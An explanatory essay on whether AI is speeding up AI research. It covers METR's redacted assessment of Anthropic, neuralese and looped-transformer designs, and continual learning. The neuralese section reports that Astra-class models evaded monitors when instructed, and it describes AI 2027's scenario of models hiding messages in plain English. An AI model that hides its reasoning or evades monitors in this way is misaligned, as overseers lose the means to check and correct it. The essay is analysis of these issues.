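According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main estimate is higher than Anthropic's own because it includes newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz says someone looking only at the public models could still argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

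Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and so weaken the main result. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would not weaken the result.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that software or a language model can grade. They said it would not surprise them if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

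A doubling on this index also depends on the scale, as Hutter's chess example would suggest. The formula makes equal steps of capability comparable from one benchmark to another, but it doesn't establish that each step is equally hard to achieve or equally useful. Capability is also getting harder to measure, because Anthropic's models now score near the top of many of the benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR post on public models.

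### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR confidently ruled out training compute as the reason Anthropic's progress had sped up, because the company's compute had kept growing but not at an accelerating rate. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* lists other possible causes, including a burst of hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. These might have started the acceleration, but METR thought they did not explain why it had lasted.

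The team's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it called this figure substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then have sped up the work by a factor of about 1.7.

Interviewees told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. They also described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

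Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had put the figure at half that. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. When discussing its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) had explained that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

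Even if the 12-fold figure is accurate, the company might move only about twice as fast. Suppose AI makes half the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole job then takes 54% of its former time, a speed-up of 1.85. If the first half took no time at all, the speed-up would still be only 2. Work that AI can't accelerate, such as training runs, comes to take up most of the schedule.

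The volume of code is another indication. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful if agents write longer programs than people do. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and Kwa says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

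METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the index began to rise faster. Rodriguez describes the rise as a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep. One better training method could produce a single bend like that by raising the pace to a new steady level. Feedback should produce a line that keeps getting steeper, but one year of data from a handful of models is too little to tell the two apart.

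### Why the evidence is hard to check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, which ran to about 100 pages in full, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and they did. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than it would like. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

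Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drove the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

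METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also pointed out that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

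In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not support its conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

A more serious discrepancy concerned Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said that the company might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July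 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to seem ahead of its rivals. But it had also set itself safety requirements that would apply once AI doubled its pace, which gave it a reason to report a figure below two. These conflicting incentives make an outside assessment valuable, even when readers can see only part of it.

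### Whether faster progress will feed on itself

Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly coming from AI doing AI research. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concludes from the assessment that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

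The arithmetic is the same as in Solomonoff's 1985 example. Anthropic needed two years for one stretch of progress and one year for the next stretch of the same size. If every later stretch takes half as long as the one before, all the rest will fit into a single year. Ord's objection applies too, because the time a training run takes can't shrink towards zero. Two stretches are also too few to confirm the pattern they suggest.

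Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought, treats the arrival of fully automated AI research and what would happen afterwards as separate questions. METR's findings persuaded him that full automation is closer than he had thought. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that they also made an intelligence explosion seem somewhat more likely, but "far from inevitable". He breaks the feedback loop into three links:

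- More capable AI supplies more research labour. This link proved much stronger than he had expected.
- More labour produces more effective research, unless experiments have to wait for chips. He changed his mind only slightly about this one.
- More research produces more capable AI. He raised his estimate here as well, because some recent progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, seems to have come more easily than earlier progress did.

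The strengths of the links multiply, so one weak link can stop an explosion. Suppose that 1% more capability yields 2% more research labour, 1% more labour yields 0.5% more effective research, and 1% more total research yields 1.2% more capability. The product is 1.2, which corresponds to r in the growth model, and progress accelerates. If a chip shortage cuts the gain in effective research from 0.5% to 0.3%, the product falls to 0.72 and progress slows down.

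Sceptics expect trouble at the middle link. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that agents can cut programming and debugging from days to hours, but that testing an idea still requires cluster time, power and clean data. Faster programmers would then spend more time waiting. Davidson replies that Anthropic has already doubled its pace without running into this problem, which rules out the strongest versions of the argument, though he accepts that the problem could appear later. Some methods may also work only in very large networks, and discovering those would require larger clusters.

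METR looked for such limits and saw no sign of a significant one over the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. But it had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The details are among the material that Anthropic removed.

The past year is a poor guide to what would happen after full automation, for two reasons. First, AI was taking over a growing share of the work, which can speed up research even if r is below 1. That acceleration ends once AI does all the work. Second, Anthropic's computing power kept growing. In the growth model, a software explosion happens with computing power held fixed, and neither Anthropic nor any other leading company has tried holding it fixed.

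### How much research the models can lead

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the result would be too high if they overestimated their own contribution. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

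This kind of extrapolation depends on the remaining tasks being like the ones AI has already taken over, but companies probably automate the easiest tasks first. The share of tasks automated is also a poor measure of AI's share of progress, because a single decision about what to train can matter more than thousands of routine experiments.

OpenAI made a similar claim the same month in *Research acceleration*, where it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's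 agents completed successfully.

An experiment outside the companies found a clearer division between engineering and research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the questions behind two AI papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. The team repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

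Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. The judges knew the subject well, but they had answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also ran on an older model than the ones behind Anthropic's latest figures. But the result agrees with what METR heard in its interviews. The agents had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer an open question, which benchmarks don't test, and people at the AI companies still do most of that work.

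Agents can speed up research without this ability, because a person with good judgement can use a hundred of them to try far more ideas than before. That is a fair description of the past year. But an intelligence explosion would require agents to have the ability themselves, because people can review only so many results in a week, and this would eventually limit the speed of research.

The writer Ramez Naam doubts that progress on real research has accelerated at all. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he looked at how OpenAI's models perform on tasks from the company's own research and judged the results to be flat. His essay appeared in September, before METR's assessment, and concerns a different company. Both findings could be right, since models may be improving very quickly at problems with clear answers but slowly at the messier problems researchers face.

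The critic Eryk Salvaggio offers a reason to expect such a gap, which is that companies train their models to do the tasks a computer can check. High scores on those tasks may show the effect of the training more than any general talent for research. This objection also applies to METR's main measurement, because the index turns benchmark scores into a rate of progress and most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks. Part of the doubling could therefore come from Anthropic getting better at training for this kind of test. METR names the index's reliance on checkable tasks as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

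The usual argument is that AI research contains so many checkable tasks that success at them is enough to matter. Faster training code saves money and time, regardless of whether the model that wrote it is generally intelligent. This argument holds for programming, and it would hold for all of research if companies could reward models for choosing good research questions. At present, the results of such a choice may take months to appear, and people then disagree about how much credit the choice deserves. A model can't learn much from such decisions through a training method that needs thousands of quick, clear scores.

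### Undisclosed designs

These figures don't show what architecture produced them. AI companies used to describe their networks in detail, but OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, and companies now normally keep such details of their leading models secret. People generally assume that these models are still transformers of some kind, but nobody outside the companies can check how far they have moved from the published designs.

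At least three changes could have contributed to Anthropic's speed-up. The network itself may be different, perhaps with a new form of attention. It may be much the same but trained with better reinforcement learning. Or the main change may be in the research process, with more agents in better scaffolds running more experiments. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which might have helped to distinguish these possibilities. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap suggests that some of the gain comes from methods competitors could copy and don't yet have, though he did not say what those methods change.

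Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared different curves for four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed this to reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A reasoning model can use the same kind of network as its predecessor, so progress sped up because people had changed the learning rule. Someone who saw only the curve might have credited a new network or AI research agents.

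The weaker claim therefore has some support, since language models are already helping to build their successors faster, but there is much less support for the stronger claim that the present architecture needs no replacement. If Anthropic's recent models contain an important new design, the company's progress is evidence that a new architecture was needed, and perhaps that AI helped to find it. Otherwise, it is evidence that the existing architecture can still be improved.

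Anthropic could test Yampolskiy's condition without publishing any design. It could give its July model and its October model the same research problems, chips and time, then compare how much each improves a third model.

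## Reasoning in vectors instead of text: the breakthrough imagined in AI 2027

*AI 2027* names a design in advance, whereas METR's figures on Anthropic do not identify the design behind the company's faster progress. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, thousands of copies of an AI researcher called Agent-2 help the company make two breakthroughs in March 2027. One is "neuralese recurrence and memory", which lets a model reason in vectors instead of text. The other is iterated distillation and amplification, which trains a model to do quickly what it could previously do only with great effort. OpenBrain combines them in Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, and runs 200,000 copies of it.

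### The bandwidth argument

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. Attention lets it look back at the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, but a result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a token. To reason for longer, a model therefore writes out its intermediate results in a chain of thought and reads them back. *AI 2027* compares this to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep taking notes.

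Neuralese recurrence would send a model's internal vectors, rather than text, back to its early layers. Neuralese memory would replace an agent's written notes with stored vectors, some for a single task and others shared by all the agents in a company.

The case for neuralese rests on how little a token can carry. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, choosing one conveys at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

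which is about the size of one number in the network's vectors. A vector of 5,280 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 84,480 bits, or roughly 5,000 times as much. *AI 2027* puts the potential gain at over 1,000 times.

These figures are maximum capacities, and a network may use only a small part of them. It would have to learn to store useful information in the vector and use it later. The bottleneck is also less severe than the comparison suggests, because attention already gives the network access to its earlier vectors, and a chain of 1,000 tokens can carry 16,600 bits.

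Many problems don't need much information carried between steps. In long multiplication, for example, each step passes on only a few digits, and more bandwidth won't help a model that gets the times tables wrong. Choosing a token may even help, because it replaces a slightly inaccurate vector with an exact symbol, which stops small errors from building up.

### Coconut

Researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, had already built a small version called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did it. They started with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and trained it on problems with written solutions. Next they replaced the first written step with vectors, then the first two, and so on until no written reasoning was left. At each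 vector step, the network's final vector became its next input. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so the vectors could hold whatever helped to predict it.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and on ProsQA, their own set of logic puzzles, in which the model has to find a path through a web of invented categories. They also ran several controls:

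| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Reasoning in text | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Staged training, blank tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Staged training, nothing in place of the text | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Vectors without the staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut easily beat written reasoning on ProsQA, but so did the versions that passed no vectors back, so nearly all of the gain came from the staged training. On GSM8k, Coconut scored ten points higher with vectors than with blank tokens, but written reasoning scored almost nine points higher still. Coconut was faster there, generating about 8 tokens and vectors per problem, compared with 25 tokens for text.

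The experiment also suggested that a vector can hold several options at once. In one puzzle, the model's most probable next step after one vector was a category called "lempus", at 0.33. After a second vector, it was a category on a different branch, at 0.87. A model reasoning in text might have chosen "lempus" and got stuck. Hao and colleagues compare reasoning in vectors to breadth-first search, which explores many paths side by side. This ability is promising, but the blank-token results show that a network didn't need to pass vectors back to solve these puzzles.

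Training is the main obstacle to using this method in a large model. In pretraining, a transformer can process every token of a passage at once because the preceding text is already known. With neuralese, each position also needs a vector that the network produces only after it finishes the previous position. A passage of 4,096 tokens would therefore take 4,096 sequential passes instead of one. The total arithmetic might be similar, but AI chips get their speed from doing many operations at once, so they would be idle most of the time. Hao and colleagues needed one extra pass for every vector, which was manageable because they used so few.

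In April 2025, *AI 2027* knew of no leading company that had put neuralese into its main models. It guessed that the gain was too small to justify the slower training, and forecast that the trade-off would look much better by April 2027 because of better techniques and a shift of computing power from pretraining to later training. The shift is a plausible reason because in reinforcement learning a model already produces its attempts one token at a time. But the step that then adjusts the weights can normally process a whole attempt at once, and neuralese would slow that down.

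### Looped transformers

Another design mostly avoids this problem by running some of the network's layers several times before producing each token. The loop repeats layers instead of moving from one token to the next, so training can still process all the tokens in a passage at once.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model with 3.5 billion weights and trained it on about 800 billion tokens. Two layers turn the text into vectors, e. A block of four layers, R, then updates a second set of vectors, s, which starts out random:

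s_i = R(e, s_(i−1))

The last two layers turn the result into a prediction. With 32 loops, the model's eight layers run a total of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 times. The number of loops varied at random during training so that users could choose it when running the model.

Under the more lenient marking, the model scored 42.1% on GSM8k with 32 loops and zero with one. It needed fewer loops on simpler tests, and its score on one of them levelled off at about eight. Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise matching model that ran the middle block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model scored 10.2% on GSM8k and the other model scored 2.2%.

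The twin used far less computing power, however, so the comparison doesn't show that looping is the best use of that power. Training the looped model took nearly as much computing as training a 32-billion-weight transformer on the same text would have. OLMo 2, an ordinary seven-billion-weight transformer trained on five times as much text, scored 66.2% on the same test.

The project also shows how a design can fail when it is scaled up. In small tests, almost every network setup worked, but the first two large runs failed before a third succeeded. In the first, the loops made the vectors for all the tokens in a passage nearly identical. In the second, the network learned to ignore the previous loop's output, so 32 loops were no better than one.

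Later looped models are more capable. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes *Ouro*, which has versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Its developers report that these match ordinary models with up to 12 billion weights on many benchmarks, and they attribute this to the models using knowledge better rather than storing more of it. This is consistent with earlier work cited in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), which found that looped networks reason about as well as ordinary ones of the same effective depth but are much worse at memorising.

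Returns to looping also diminish. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) ran a four-layer block up to 12 times and found that accuracy followed

accuracy = α · log(D) + β

where D is the effective depth and α and β are constants for each type of task. Going from 4 layers to 8 therefore adds as many points as going from 24 to 48. *Parcae* (2026) found that the benefit of adding loops to a finished model levels off too.

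Looping saves memory, which matters when a model has to fit on a phone or a crowded chip. *Parcae* kept the number of weights fixed and found that the best way to use ten times the training compute was to run about 2.5 times as many loops and train on six times as much text. The case for looping is weaker if the developer can choose the size of the network. Under the law that *Truncate or Not?* (2026) fitted to its experiments, a looped model performs like an ordinary one trained with less compute, and the reduction is set by dividing the looped model's compute by a penalty. If the penalty were 1.25, for example, a looped model that trained for 100 days would only match an ordinary model that trained for 80.

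These studies mostly used small networks, and a scaling law fitted to them may not hold for the largest ones. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* mentions one looped design whose advantage grew with scale, but its data and architecture are proprietary.

### BDH-CQ

The company Pathway wants to replace the transformer altogether. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica in *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026) that words are not the best way to reason. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, August 2026) describes a Pathway model with only 150 million weights that solves visual puzzles without using words.

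The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which each task gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. BDH-CQ updates a memory with each example in turn, while its weights stay fixed. It then refines a set of vectors in a loop, using the memory on each pass, and turns the final vectors into a grid.

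It solved 118 of the 400 public test puzzles (29.5%) within two attempts each. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2% on its low setting. Engdahl and colleagues put their model's cost at $0.0007 per puzzle and Luna's at $0.04. That 57-fold difference fell to about 11-fold when OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Two earlier recursive networks, HRM and TRM, cost well over a dollar per puzzle because they had to adjust their weights using the test puzzles' examples.

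The 11-fold figure calls for caution because it compares Pathway's hardware cost with the price OpenAI charges customers. Luna is also a general-purpose model, while Pathway trained BDH-CQ on puzzles of this kind. The same paper lists a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for another setting with the same score, which would reduce the advantage to about threefold.

Outsiders have replicated the main result, although the auditors the paper calls independent are also co-authors. In Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, says he replicated it too. According to the article, many models score much higher on the benchmark.

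More looping raised BDH-CQ's score from 21% to 27% and then to 29.5% across three levels of effort. But the model had trouble extending what it had learned. Engdahl and colleagues asked it to sort coloured bars by length after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was nearly perfect with five bars, but got 29 of 36 right with six and only 1 of 24 with eight. When they added an example with eight bars, it solved 13 of 24. A researcher has to handle problems longer than any worked example, so this weakness matters more here than the model's low price.

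Pathway plans a version with 600 billion weights, 4,000 times as many as the current one. The paper mentions early experiments in which the model improved with size as transformers do, but it gives no data from them and doesn't disclose the model's dimensions or exact update rules. BDH-CQ is good evidence that a small specialised network can reason in vectors with little computation, but it hasn't been tested on AI research, or even on ordinary language tasks.

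### Whether the leading companies use it

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model loops its layers. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the report likened the design to that of Geiping and colleagues. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised the report as alarmist. But according to Fortune (2026), they also explained that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which in effect confirms that Astra loops to some extent.

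The extent seems small. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that Pachocki said the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calls looping a tiny change to the architecture and gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a published model that runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that further passes brought almost no gain and made training much slower.

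Raschka adds that looping gives a model more computation between tokens, as making it bigger would, but does not by itself hide the model's written reasoning. In a looped transformer, a train of thought still has to pass through a token after each set of loops. Astra's looping, as described, therefore falls short of the neuralese in *AI 2027*, where a train of thought could continue in vectors for thousands of steps. In *The Specter Of Neuralese*, written that September, Alexander recalls that critics had called neuralese a misleading invention, and asks whether Astra's version is the same thing.

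No leading company is publicly known to use the full version. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed recurrent depth, but that doesn't mean they have adopted it. A project called *OpenMythos* has built a looped model as a guess at the design of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the project's disclaimer calls the work speculation.

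Companies also have a safety reason to avoid neuralese. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that because a transformer's long reasoning has to pass through text, people can read it and look for signs of misbehaviour. Neuralese would remove much of that protection. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring how many consecutive steps a network can take without producing text, and recommends that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

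This restraint may weaken. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors when testers instructed them to, and *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". If a company can learn less from reading a model's reasoning, it gives up less by moving that reasoning into vectors.

### How much the forecast depends on neuralese

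*AI 2027* treats this step as uncertain. It says that its uncertainty rises substantially after 2026, and that events in 2027 could plausibly go five times slower or faster. If neuralese doesn't arrive, it suggests, models might reason in an efficient artificial language that people can't easily read, or learn to hide messages in harmless-looking English. It also allows that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly honest English, which would make the story more optimistic.

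Hidden messages in English would make a model harder to monitor without making it better at research. So neuralese matters in the story partly because it lets AIs deceive people, and the forecast of automated research doesn't require it. That forecast relies more on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and assumes that the trend will keep getting faster. Several smaller improvements could sustain that trend without neuralese. The acceleration at Anthropic, for example, is not known to have involved it.

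The step also looks modest in the scenario's own figures. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress before the breakthroughs, and Agent-3 raises it only to four times the normal pace, because better programming soon runs into other bottlenecks. In the growth model, a one-time boost to research labour from a better network would speed up progress but leave r unchanged, unless the network also changed how quickly ideas get harder to find or how well extra researchers work together.

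A July 2025 note on AI 2027 moved the authors' median forecast back by a year and a half but kept a superhuman coder in 2027 as a serious possibility. A December note corrected a graph and added that some of the authors had held later dates from the start, including one whose median for a superhuman coder had been 2030. Neither note changes the account of neuralese.

Iterated distillation and amplification may be the more important of the two breakthroughs. *Amplification* uses extra computing power to get better answers from a model, by letting it think longer, call tools or make many attempts. *Distillation* then trains a new model to produce those answers directly. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. If its attempts are independent and a reliable checker picks out the correct ones, ten attempts at each problem will solve about 97% of the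 set. Training on the correct answers might raise the first-try rate to 50%, and the next round could start from there with harder problems.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo improved in this way. It used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, then trained the network to choose them. A computer can check who won a game of Go, and it can also check answers in mathematics and programming. The scenario's breakthrough extends this method to work whose quality is a matter of judgement, assuming models have become good enough to judge it. If they haven't, each round trains the next model to repeat the judge's mistakes. Even in the scenario, Agent-3 is worse at deciding which research to pursue than at programming.

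## Systems that keep learning from experience after training

Iterated distillation and amplification needs a new training run for every round of improvement. Between runs the model's weights stay fixed, so it learns nothing lasting from its work. With continual learning, the system would keep learning from experience while in use, without waiting for the next run. Some prominent researchers think AI can't improve itself very far without continual learning.

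### Whether fixed weights are a limit

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. The model has the knowledge it gained in training and whatever is in its context, the text it can process at once. When the context is gone, the model loses anything it worked out there.

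Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, calls language models a dead end for this reason among others. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, host Dwarkesh Patel summarizes Sutton's argument that however much companies scale up language models, they will still need a new architecture that can learn on the job, which would remove the need for a separate training phase.

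Learning from experience after training could matter a great deal in research. Someone who spends three months on an idea that fails usually has a better sense of what to try next, and much of that sense is hard to put into words.

The counterargument is that language models already have substitutes for lasting memory. A long context can hold the record of a whole project, and an agent can keep written notes for later. Even *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) counts adaptation within a context as a form of learning from experience. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its benchmark score by rewriting the scaffold around a fixed model.

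Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and later co-founded Core Automation, thinks these substitutes fall short. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese article on the company, he points out that coding tools have to compress their context after a while and lose detail each time. For example, an agent that reads and writes 100 tokens a second would fill a million-token context in less than three hours.

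Retraining gets past that limit, since a company can collect its model's failures and train the next model on them. Tworek objects that the laboratory is then doing the learning instead of the model. This is a fair criticism of a product, but it matters less to an intelligence explosion, which requires the whole research process to improve. If AI agents collected the failures and ran the training, the process could keep improving even if no single model learned anything after its own training. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, without any known use of continual learning. Fixed weights have therefore not stopped progress from speeding up so far, but they do delay the use of each lesson until the next training run.

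### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers could avoid the wait between training runs by continuing to train a model while people use it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old.

A network with only two weights shows how this happens. Suppose it predicts whether an animal can fly, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Its prediction is the first weight if the animal is a bird, plus the second if the bird is a penguin. After many sparrows and gulls, the bird weight is 1 and the penguin weight is 0. Given its first penguin, the network predicts 1 + 0 = 1, which is wrong. Both weights contributed to the prediction, so the standard learning rule lowers both equally, to 0.5 and −0.5. The network now gets penguins right, but its prediction for a sparrow has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

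Weights of 1 and −1 would give the right answer for both animals, and the network would approach those weights if it were trained on sparrows and penguins alternately. Ordinary training similarly mixes all the data together. A system that learns while in use has to take experiences in the order they come. It could store old examples and replay them, but the store would keep growing, and replaying it would take longer and longer.

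Networks can also suffer from "loss of plasticity", in which long training gradually leaves them unable to learn new things. Sutton described both problems in a lecture at MIT in May 2026. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports him saying that the field had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and still did not have it. He thought solutions were starting to take shape, including continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used parts of the network so that they can learn again.

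### The Era of Experience

David Silver led the reinforcement-learning work behind AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. He and Sutton argue that AI trained to imitate people is unlikely to surpass them in many important fields, because new theorems and inventions are not in the data. They want agents to produce most of their own data by acting and observing the results, and they propose four changes:

- An agent should have one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, instead of many short conversations.
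- It should act through computers, instruments and robots as well as by exchanging text with people.
- Its rewards should come from measured results, such as the strength of a new material.
- It should learn how to reason and plan from experience instead of copying human reasoning.

The third change addresses a weakness in training on human opinion. If an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the agent can't learn to propose good experiments that the expert underrates. But measured results can also mislead. For example, a language tutor rewarded for its student's exam results might teach only what is on the exam. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could adjust which measurements count and how much. They offer this only as a sketch, and an agent could still exploit whatever the users failed to notice.

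"Welcome to the Era of Experience" takes its main evidence from AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. This additional experience took it beyond what the original proofs contained.

AlphaProof had a perfect evaluator, but most real-world problems don't have one. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning agents never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems. They believe that today's technology is a good enough foundation for doing so, but they report no experiment of their own. AI companies have since adopted part of the programme by training language models on tasks that a computer can check, but learning from a long stream of experience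 is still the hard part.

### OaK

Sutton's OaK architecture is a more specific plan for such an agent. The name stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving combined with a rule for when to stop, and knowledge is the agent's prediction of what will happen if it carries an option through. MIT CSAIL's outline of the lecture lists five steps that the agent repeats. In a household robot, they might go like this:

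1. Create a new feature, meaning something the robot can detect, such as "the drawer is open".
2. Pose the subproblem of making that feature true.
3. Learn to solve the subproblem. The solution is an option: pull the handle, and stop when the drawer is open.
4. Learn a model of what the option does. Opening the drawer takes three seconds and reveals the spoons.
5. Plan with the model. To stir the soup, the robot can decide to open the drawer and take a spoon without planning every movement of its arm.

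"Holding a spoon" can then become a feature itself, so the robot gradually learns to plan in larger steps. No programmer has to list the subproblems beforehand. In the lecture, Sutton showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and described the baby as setting itself problems, such as how to make a toy repeat a sound.

OaK would also give every weight its own learning speed, which the agent would adjust from experience. This could reduce forgetting. In the bird example, if the penguin weight learned nine times as fast as the bird weight, the same correction would lower the penguin weight by 0.9 and the bird weight by only 0.1. The answer for a sparrow would be 0.9 instead of 0.5. Finding the right speeds for billions of weights is difficult when nobody knows which facts will stay true.

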